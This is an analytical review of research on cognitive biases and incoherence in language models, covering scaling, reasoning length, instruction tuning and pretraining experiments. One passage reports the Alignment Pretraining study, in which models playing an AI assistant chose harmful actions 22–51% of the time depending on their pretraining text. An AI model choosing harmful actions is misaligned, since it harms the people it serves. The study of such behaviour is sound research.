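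The forecast could also hold with the right prompt. If the training text includes work by careful writers, a prompt may lead the model to answer as one of them would, and a larger model should be better at this. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) examined 11 tasks on which larger models had done worse. With a single worked example in the prompt, performance on every task either stopped falling with size or recovered in the largest models. When the examples included reasoning steps, performance on many of the tasks improved steadily with size. But someone had to write suitable examples for each task, which requires knowing in advance what the model will get wrong.

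General instructions to be rational seem to help much less. Bini and colleagues told 12 models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 to think of themselves as rational investors who maximise expected utility. Rational answers rose by 4.3% on questions about preferences and 3.3% on questions about beliefs. On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of common human mistakes and telling the models to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29% compared with the short instruction alone.

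Bini and colleagues blame information overload for this last result. Describing the mistakes may instead have made the models more likely to repeat them, as happened when Yechiam and Tarabeih put descriptions of biased people in their prompts. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Newer models may also follow such instructions better.

The small benefit of the short instruction may have come from extra calculation. On the questions about preferences, the instruction raised the share of answers that the models labelled analytical by 11.4%, and analytical answers were about 40% more likely to be rational. Multiplying these figures gives 4.6%, close to the whole effect. However, the response format listed the choice before the label, so the models may have labelled their reasoning to fit an answer they had already given. If the benefit does come from calculation, giving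 a model room to reason should work better than telling it to be rational.

Finally, like Yudkowsky's actress, a model may be able to give the coherent answer but not give it by default. More pretraining could then increase its ability to be coherent even as its usual answers became more like those of humans.

This reply defends the forecast only as a claim about what models can do, while users are affected by what they actually do. Sun and colleagues' coding agents wrote flawed code even though they could often find the flaws themselves. The reply also needs evidence for each model and each mistake, because otherwise a defender could explain any contradiction as hidden knowledge. It is weakest for preferences, where there may be no coherent answer for the model to know.

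If this reasoning is right, each use of compute should have the following effects:

| Use of compute | Limit-caused incoherence | Imitated incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Mostly falls, but separate calls and the direction of learned facts still cause some | Moves towards the human level for the context, from above or below |
| Averaging repeated samples | Noise falls and the persistent part stays | Noise falls and shared mistakes become more regular |
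| More reasoning tokens | Falls if the model has the information and combines it | Falls if the model notices a rule and follows it |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | Falls on the kinds of question covered | Falls where a correct answer exists, with less effect on preferences |

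## What has happened as models grew larger and reasoned longer

If imitation causes much of a model's incoherence, larger models should approach the human level of incoherence from above or below. Incoherence should instead fall as models grow larger and reason longer if a shortage of computation causes it.

In an early study, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found signs of both patterns when they gave OpenAI's models questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. The weakest models made mistakes with no clear pattern, stronger ones made the mistakes that people make, and ChatGPT mostly answered correctly. We would expect mistakes to become more human-like as models got better at predicting people, although a model also has to understand a trick question before it can fall for it. We can't attribute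 ChatGPT's improvement to size alone, because OpenAI had also trained it on human ratings. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites the study as an early sign that post-training changes which biases a model has.

### Preferences and beliefs in twelve models

Bini and colleagues compared twelve models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. In each family, they tested a large model from GPT-4's generation, a smaller one from the same generation and an older one. They took six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs from the psychology literature, and asked each model every question 100 times. They counted an answer as rational if it followed expected utility theory or the rules of probability, human-like if it matched the most common human mistake, and "other" if it did neither.

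Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs but fewer about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with three for Claude 3 Haiku and one for Claude 2. Across all four families, the estimated changes in percentage points were:

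| Comparison | Rational, preferences | Human-like, preferences | Rational, beliefs | Human-like, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger against smaller | −33 | +22 (not significant) | +24 | −16 |

On one question, from Tversky and Kahneman's paper about the Linda problem, all four large models answered correctly in all 100 runs. But on the pair about gaining or losing $500, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B took the sure option both times in every run. The first three models' incoherence is persistent, because they contradicted themselves the same way every time. The prompt contained both versions of the question, but also an instruction to treat the two scenarios as completely separate, which may have discouraged the models from comparing their answers.

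The finding about preferences is less secure than the one about beliefs. There were only six preference questions, and the usual tests of statistical significance are unreliable with so few. Asking each question 100 times helps little when a model nearly always gives the same answer. Models that give fewer rational answers also don't always give more human-like ones. On a question about how people weigh probabilities, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave "other" answers every time. Some "other" answers are coherent, such as gambling in both versions of the $500 question.

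The comparison by size is also affected by other differences between the models. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but it came out a year later and scored slightly higher on a test of general knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). The two Llama 3 models are a better test of size because their architectures and training data are similar, but the regressions combine them with the other model families.

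Bini and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to finance. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 values from a random process and forecast later ones. Each value was the previous value multiplied by a fixed number ρ, plus noise. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, and so did the smaller models. The larger models' forecasts for the next value implied a ρ close to the true one, but their forecasts for five steps ahead implied a ρ that was too high.

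This looks like incoherence as well as error. If ρ is 0.4 and the current value is 50, the forecast should be 20 for the next step and about 0.5 for five steps ahead (50 × 0.4⁵). If a model forecast 20 for the next step and 10 for five steps ahead, the first forecast would imply a ρ of 0.4 and the second a ρ of about 0.72. The models were told only that the process was stable and random, so their forecasts may have fit a different kind of process. But telling them its exact form made their one-step forecasts more biased.

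In the second task, models decided how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of the chart show high returns. Bini and colleagues report that larger models depended more on this feature than smaller ones. But the smaller models had invested slightly less when those parts showed high returns, and adding the coefficients gives a net effect of −0.002 for GPT-4, 0.017 for Claude 3 Opus and −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Claude 3 Opus shows an effect with the same sign as people's, while in the other two the smaller models' opposite effect had mostly disappeared.

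Training on ratings may have caused the split, as Bini and colleagues conjecture, but pretraining could also produce it. Textbooks give the correct answer to the Linda problem, but people writing about their own financial choices have no correct answer to give. A larger model could therefore learn the right answer to one kind of question and the usual human answer to the other.

Instructions changed the models' answers only slightly. Telling them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors reduced the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points, about as much as the rational-investor instruction had raised it. Both effects are much smaller than the 33-point difference between larger and smaller models. If human-like preferences were just a role the models played by default, we might expect a larger effect, though a single sentence may not be enough to change the role.

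### Bias and the amount of reasoning

None of those twelve models was trained to reason at length before answering. Kraishan tested models that were, using the benchmark from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 30,000 tests covering 30 biases in 200 management scenarios. Each test has a control version and a version with a detail intended to trigger the bias, such as an irrelevant number, and the model answers both on a fixed scale. Malberg and colleagues had found biases in the same direction as people's across the 20 models they tested.

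Kraishan selected five tests for each of six biases and gave them to seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. With ten samples for each setting, this took 12,350 calls. The score for a test was

s = k(μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_T and μ_C are the average answers with and without the triggering detail, and n is the number of options. k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means a shift in the same direction as people's answers. If the detail moves the average answer from 4 to 6 on an 11-point scale, and people also shift upward, the score is 0.2.

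Reasoning models were no less biased than their non-reasoning counterparts. Their average bias score, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. This measure partly reflects noise, because chance differences between two averages cannot cancel out when the sign is dropped. For example, if a model's answers on an 11-point scale had a standard deviation of 2, ten samples of each version would give an average score of about 0.07 even if the model had no bias.

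Kraishan also varied how much the models could reason, requesting limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three positive limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all of them. Reasoning could not be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which often exceeded the lowest positive limit and averaged between 1,300 and 1,620 tokens across the three. Because the models did not follow the limits closely, Kraishan compared bias with the tokens each model actually used, and found that bias did not reliably fall in any model as token use rose.

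Claude provides the best test, because the same model went from no reasoning to several hundred tokens. Its average bias rose by 0.003 for each doubling of tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the whole increase in reasoning is unlikely to have reduced the average by more than about 0.03. For comparison, the averages for the other three families were between 0.24 and 0.30. So a few hundred tokens of reasoning probably did little to reduce Claude's biases. The experiment provides much less evidence about long reasoning, because no model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any test, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 per answer in Potash's study.

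The direction of the biases was more surprising than their size:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on an irrelevant number | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing as a gain or a loss | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalating commitment to a past decision | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Favouring evidence for an existing belief | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
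| Availability (relying on what comes easily to mind) | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

All seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as humans, but framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion in the opposite direction. With only five tests per bias, a few unusual scenarios could have produced some of these results. Only anchoring and framing were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

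A reversed framing effect is still incoherent, because the answer depends on wording that should not matter. But it is not a copy of the human effect, and it is hard to see why a lack of computation would push every model away from the human answer. Kraishan suggests that post-training may have overcorrected the bias.

The loss aversion result may not be incoherence. Kraishan notes that an agent that maximised expected value would produce the same reversal. Such an agent would not change its answer because of an irrelevant detail, so if Kraishan is right, the two versions of the test must differ in something that matters, and changing the answer could be reasonable.

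Anchoring fits either explanation, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Kraishan found that telling models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five tests, and contrasted this with the failure of longer reasoning. But the average reduction was only 0.015 and not quite statistically significant. The comparison of reasoning lengths could easily have missed an effect that small, so this is weak evidence that restating the numbers works better than longer reasoning.

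### A comparison of 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found a clearer benefit from size. They wrote 220 scenarios covering eight biases, filled in the details of each in 25 ways, and presented every version at five levels of detail. They tested 45 models, which gave more than 2.8 million answers. A model's resistance score is the share of its answers that did not show the bias.

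In the Qwen2.5 family, the average score rose from 0.43 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.61 at 7 billion and 0.69 at 32 billion. The 72-billion model did no better. This pattern is a better guide than the paper's headline figure of 39.5%, which is described as the share of cases in which size can reduce bias in the abstract, but as the largest reduction in the conclusion.

The improvement also varied between biases. Resistance to confirmation bias rose from 0.40 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.91 in the largest, while resistance to representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) stayed near 0.4. Adding detail to the prompt reduced most biases but made models more likely to attribute behaviour to a person's character when the situation could explain it.

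Reasoning models did better in some comparisons. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developer of Qwen2.5, scored 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary model of the same size. QwQ scored higher on all eight biases, by more than 0.15 on three of them, although Knipper and colleagues say that reasoning helped specifically with framing. But the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen did no better than the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size. Reasoning may help only once a model is capable enough, though a few pairs of models cannot establish that.

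The results probably differ from Kraishan's largely because the questions differ. In Knipper and colleagues' example of framing, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and the other an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better. A model that chooses the second may have skipped that calculation, so more computation should help. Kraishan's measure instead compares answers to two versions of a scenario given to the model separately. As with the $500 gambles, longer reasoning may reveal no mistake in either answer.

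Some answers that count as biased in the larger study are coherent. In one example, the model chooses between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. Knipper and colleagues count the sure option as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average. But someone who consistently dislikes risk could choose the sure option. The scenarios also have no control version, so a model could choose the biased option for a reason unrelated to the bias. The study is good evidence that larger models come closer to the answers the researchers considered rational, but weaker evidence that larger models contradict themselves less.

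### Cycles in models' preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for contradictions directly. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were much less likely to have preferences that formed a cycle among three random outcomes. For the largest models, the probability was below 1%.

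Less noise could account for much of this fall. Suppose that a model has a consistent ranking but picks the lower-ranked outcome with probability e each time. Its pairwise choices among three outcomes then form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This is 25% for a model that guesses, 9% if e is 0.1, and about 1% if e is 0.01. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more decisively, which fits this explanation. But the result still limits how common persistent cycles can be in the largest models, because if they were common, the figure would have stayed above 1%.

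Chawla and colleagues found systematic inconsistencies in seven models, using a stricter rule about how often a model makes each choice. Their items may also have been harder to rank, which would give a model more chances to be inconsistent. For example, choosing the funnier of two jokes is probably harder than choosing between a parrot and a change in the law.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

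P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ uses the bell curve to convert the difference in utility into a probability. The equation predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. But when open-ended questions replaced the paired choices, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility only slightly more than 60% of the time.

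One result went the other way. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts delayed by up to five years. Under exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces the value of money by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better, the value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. As models grew larger, hyperbolic curves fitted their choices better and exponential curves fitted them worse.

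Hyperbolic discounting can make someone change their mind as time passes. Suppose a person values an amount t months away by dividing it by 1 + 0.25t. They prefer $1,000 now to $1,200 in a month, because the $1,200 is worth $960 to them. But they prefer $1,200 in 13 months, which is worth $282 to them, to $1,000 in 12 months, which is worth $250. A year later, they will want to reverse that choice. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether the models would reverse their choices in this way. In Bini and colleagues' study, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer to a question about hyperbolic discounting at least 93% of the time, while GPT-4 always gave the rational one.

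Critics of the study have objected to how it treats the order of the options. A model that always answers "A" contradicts itself whenever the options swap places, but averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent. A defender can reply that the prompt did not allow ties, so always answering "A" may be how the model expresses indifference. Even so, the averaging removes one kind of incoherence before the test for cycles begins.

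The preferences may also depend on the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked the model which of two states of the world it prefers, and its answer may not account for the fact that saving one group means letting the other die. Some of these differences shrank when critics made this explicit in the question. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently under one wording but rank them differently under another.

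Coherent preferences are not enough to show that models do more than parrot their training text, although Mazeika and colleagues argue that they are. Most people prefer some of these outcomes to others and would seldom form cycles among very different ones, so a model that predicted people well would seldom do so either. The researchers themselves suggest that larger models have similar preferences because their pretraining text overlaps. We would expect the results on cycles whether larger models were overcoming their own limits or imitating people more accurately.

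### Error-incoherence and the dispute over it

Hägele and colleagues studied how much models' errors vary between attempts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Their measure of error-incoherence is

variance / (bias² + variance)

This share rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had much higher error-incoherence. Longer reasoning was not necessarily the cause, because a model whose reasoning goes wrong may both write more and give an unpredictable answer. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for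 every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. As Qwen3 models grew, it fell on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger transformers made smaller errors, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. The algorithm followed one fixed rule, so inconsistent training data cannot explain these errors, which makes them a fairly clean example of incoherence caused by a model's own limits.

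Critics objected that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is not what people usually mean by incoherence. If a small model's squared bias and variance are both 0.20, and a larger model's are 0.01 and 0.05, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 83% even though the larger model's answers vary far less. They also argued that the paper overstated the effect of size, because error-incoherence fell or stayed level in many of the comparisons.

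Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that developers are already working to reduce total error, and that the measure is meant to show what the remaining failures will look like. If those failures are mostly due to variance, a model that does something unintended is less likely to pursue the same unintended goal each time. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the measure "error incoherence" throughout and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

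Sohl-Dickstein's reply is reasonable as a defence of the measure, since random failures and failures that all go in the same direction pose different risks. But it means that the results are little evidence of whether larger models contradict themselves less. GPT-4 made the same pair of incompatible choices about $500 in all 100 runs, so there was no variance to measure.

### Contamination and changes in post-training

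Contamination is a particular problem for Bini and colleagues' psychology questions, which reuse the original experiments' wording and amounts with few changes. Thousands of articles and textbooks discuss these experiments, and a model could learn from them both the correct answer and the answer most people give. Larger models memorize more of their training text, so contamination could make them more rational on some questions and more human-like on others.

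Contamination could even produce the split between beliefs and preferences, because writing about the Linda problem usually explains why the popular answer is wrong, while writing about the $500 gambles often presents the popular answers as a fact about how people value gains and losses. But contamination is unlikely to explain why larger models made better short-term forecasts, because Bini and colleagues generated new data for the forecasting charts. The improvement in beliefs therefore seems at least partly real, while the change in preferences remains more doubtful.

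The other studies depend less on famous questions. Knipper and colleagues wrote new scenarios, although a model may still recognise a familiar type of problem. The Malberg benchmark was public before many of Kraishan's models came out, so some of those models may have been trained on its tests.

Post-training is harder to rule out. Newer and older models differ in post-training as well as in size and data, and so do many larger and smaller models of the same generation. Developers often train a small model to reproduce a large one's answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was trained this way from Gemini 1.5 Pro and may have some of the same biases as a result. That would make the effect of size look smaller than it is.

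Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one has the same problem. QwQ-32B was trained differently from Qwen2.5-32B and also reasons more, so either difference could explain its higher scores. Kraishan's comparisons within Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 avoid this because only the reasoning changed, but neither model averaged more than about 800 reasoning tokens on any test.

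## Experiments that change how a model is trained

Imitated incoherence should disappear if the training text becomes coherent. The most direct test is therefore to change only the training text and see whether the incoherence changes. Nobody seems to have done this in full for human-like incoherence, but several experiments have changed one stage of training or planted known errors in the text.

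### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that uses example instructions with good responses. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Instructed to Bias* (2024), compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases:

- **The decoy effect.** A $130 phone has a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone has a rating of 60. Someone picks the cheaper phone, but switches to the $350 one when the list also includes a $438 phone rated 60. No stable ordering of the phones fits both choices.
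- **The certainty effect.** People prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. This is another version of the Allais paradox.
- **Belief bias.** People judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether they believe its conclusion.

Each test had a version with the feature that triggers the bias and a version without it. The score is the difference in how often the model chose the target answer, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the human direction. The GPT-3 column shows the base model, a version tuned on instructions, and a version with reinforcement learning as well:

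| Bias | GPT-3 | T5, base and tuned | Mistral, base and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, 0.19, 0.21 | −0.03, 0.50 | 0.01, 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.03, 0.39 | 0.05, 0.31 |

The tuned models scored higher in every row, although the increase in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Tuning raised Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.24 when the decoy favoured the more expensive product, but lowered T5's from 0.02 to −0.18.

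A base model can score zero for bias because it doesn't treat the prompt as a choice, so a higher score after tuning doesn't prove that tuning created the bias. In the decoy test, the base GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues therefore added a few unrelated examples of the format to the base models' prompts, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. Most scores stayed low, but Mistral's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. At least in that case, the base model already had the bias, and tuning mainly made the model answer in a way that revealed it.

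### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) swapped the tuning data between two models to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated this with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the trained parameters. This gave 12 models, and they added the developers' own tuned versions of OLMo and T5.

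They then scored all 14 models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the Malberg benchmark. If biases come from the tuning data, models tuned on the same instructions should have similar scores across the 32 biases. If they come from pretraining, models built on the same base model should have similar scores.

Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. The silhouette is

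(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all the models. It is close to 0 when the grouping explains nothing and 1 when the groups are perfectly tight. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by tuning data gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. A clustering program that could choose any two groups also reached only 0.104.

The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is small. Models with the same base were on average 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same tuning data were 4% closer. Much of the remaining variation came from the random seeds. With different seeds, OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are), although its general knowledge scores hardly changed.

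Individual biases also followed different patterns. These are averages over the three seeds:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing follows the base model, while loss aversion seems to follow the tuning data. With 32 biases and three seeds, chance alone would produce some patterns like these. The framing row is also suspect because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and a reduced version of Flan. The developers' version of T5, fully tuned on Flan, had a framing score of 0.44. LoRA may therefore understate how much tuning can change a bias.

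The researchers repeated the comparison with six models that other groups had fully tuned. Three used Llama 2 and three used Mistral, and each was tuned on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette of 0.096, against 0.014 for tuning data. This agrees with the main result, but there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even the best split would come up by chance one time in ten. Tulu-2 also includes examples from both Flan and ShareGPT, so the tuning sets overlapped in both experiments, which would make the tuning data look less important.

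Even if the base model matters most, the biases need not come from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in their pretraining text, but also in size, architecture and training task. OLMo predicts the next token from left to right. T5 learned to fill in gaps, and it processes the whole prompt in both directions before it writes an answer. "Pretraining" in this experiment therefore covers both imitation and the model's own limits.

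Wu and colleagues argued that left-to-right processing makes anchoring unavoidable, but the T5 models, which do not read prompts that way, had an average anchoring score of 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the OLMo models. Left-to-right processing is therefore not necessary for anchoring, though it could still contribute. The comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral gives slightly more support to training text as the cause, because their architectures are much more alike than those of T5 and OLMo, and the models still grouped by base model. But the developers of Llama 2 and Mistral have not published the training text, and the models differ in other ways.

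Pretraining can also affect a model indirectly, through the reward used in post-training. Developers often train a reward model to predict people's ratings, usually starting from a base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about agency, while those built on Gemma tended to favour words about communion, or connection with others. More rating data reduced the difference, but in one set of reward models a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 ratings. A bias that a model learns from the reward could therefore come from the pretraining of the reward model's base model rather than from the raters.

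### Errors that disappear when many writers are combined

A model can imitate people and still make fewer mistakes than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models were never given the board or the rules, and received no reward for good moves.

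The result depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move with the probability it has learned. Near 0, it nearly always picks the most probable move. At 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

Picking the most probable move works like a vote among the players. Suppose 100 players face the same position, 40 find the best move, and the other 60 split evenly among six different mistakes. The best move wins with 40 votes, against 10 for each mistake. A model that imitates these players finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time at a temperature near 0. But if all 60 players make the same mistake, the mistake wins by 60 votes to 40, and the model makes it every time at a temperature near 0.

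Zhang and colleagues proved that without a low temperature, a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best player it learned from, provided that all the players face the same positions equally often. Its expected result is the average of theirs. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. We would expect this pattern if players make occasional blunders that others avoid.

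The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players' moves are less varied, so there are fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove. They found that variety fell as the rating limit rose, although they could measure it only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames.

Likewise, a vote can remove contradictions that come from people's random slips, but not those that most people share. So a model that is more coherent than people may still be imitating them, and we need to know which kind of human error has disappeared.

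Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on invented facts, which let them control every mistake. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained further on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave the most probable answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

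Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can overcome mistakes that most people share. If people write mainly about what they know, the text on each subject comes mostly from those who understand it. In their simulation, models reached nearly perfect accuracy when enough experts kept to their own subjects, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts. However, they seem to have drawn each expert's errors separately, so the simulation did not directly test a shared misconception. This also works only if someone is right, so it could help with the Linda problem but not with the $500 gambles.

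### Changing the pretraining text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed pretraining text on a large scale, although they measured something other than coherence. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they have read about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture on about 550 billion tokens, and asked each to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in the role of an AI assistant. These are the shares of harmful choices before post-training:

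| Pretraining text | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% of documents added, showing AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% of documents added, showing AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Because size and architecture were the same, the differences must come from the text. Many of the added documents were news articles, research papers and stories that described an AI system's behaviour. Yechiam and Tarabeih had shown that a model can adopt behaviour described in its prompt, and this experiment shows that descriptions in pretraining can have a similar effect. But the model was playing an AI and had been trained on descriptions of AI, and descriptions of human biases might have less influence.

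The effects partly persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose harmful actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on more text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the ordinary one, so a change in pretraining text does not always have the same effect after post-training as before it.

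*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) came closer to testing contradictions. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on worked mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some versions, while in others all errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. A model that copied the frequencies in its text would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

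Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the possible errors added together, because comparing it with each error separately can be misleading. Suppose that a model assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and 10% to each of five possible errors. The correct solution is then five times as likely as any single error, even though the model has only copied the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov withdrew several conclusions from an earlier version of the paper because they depended on comparisons with single errors.

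A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability when the errors were random, so it partly filtered them out. It gave no such advantage when the errors followed a false rule. Krestnikov then trained larger models on a bigger collection of problems, with these results:

| Training text | 418 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 97.9% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
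| Correct solutions and random errors | 56.8% | 55.5% | 56.6% |
| Correct solutions and one false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 49.3% |

This is the clearest available evidence that a larger model can preserve a contradiction in its training text. The top row shows that the models could learn the correct method, but when half the text followed a false rule, making the model seven times larger changed almost nothing. A model with 50% accuracy would contradict itself about half the time if it solved the same problem twice.

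The experiment has important limits. The problems were artificial, and a real corpus usually contains clues about which writers are reliable. Krestnikov did not increase the amount of training text with model size. One false rule of a different design did lose some probability to the correct answer, keeping 56% in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov does not know why. The models also had no post-training and could not check an answer before giving it.

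*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) suggests that the simpler approach of finding the training examples behind a bias in a finished model and deleting them will rarely work. The paper tested four instruction-tuned models on 4,442 groups of questions that allow many answers, and counted a model as biased if it kept giving the same answer. Between 36% and 78% of the groups produced a bias, but only about a quarter of these biases persisted when the question was framed differently. The paper could not trace most of the biases to any single example in the tuning data. Experiments on the origin of a bias will therefore usually have to change many documents at once.

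### Training without human examples

If a system shows human-like distortions without having seen any human behaviour, imitation cannot be their only source. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model with 10 million parameters on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. These are the calculations needed to find the expected value of a gamble or the present value of a delayed payment. The training data contained no sentences or human choices.

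The researchers then looked at the model's internal representations of numbers. Its representation of probabilities was distorted much as people's judgments are, with values near 0.5 closer together than values near 0 or 1. Its representation of money was steeper for losses than for gains, as in loss aversion. These curves looked human only when the equations used realistic numbers, with probabilities appearing as often as they do in English phrases and amounts of money as often as they do in payments from British bank accounts. The distortions were weaker when the numbers were evenly spread.

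A statistical model using these representations explained 71% of the variation in human choices between gambles in a large dataset, compared with 52% for prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of such choices. But the researchers fitted the statistical model to the human choices, and it had far more adjustable parameters than prospect theory. The arithmetic model made no choices itself, so the experiment leaves open whether it would choose incoherently. The experiment does show that training text can produce human-like distortions without containing any examples of them, so a researcher who changes a corpus and sees a bias change still has to rule out other differences between the corpora, such as how often certain numbers occur.

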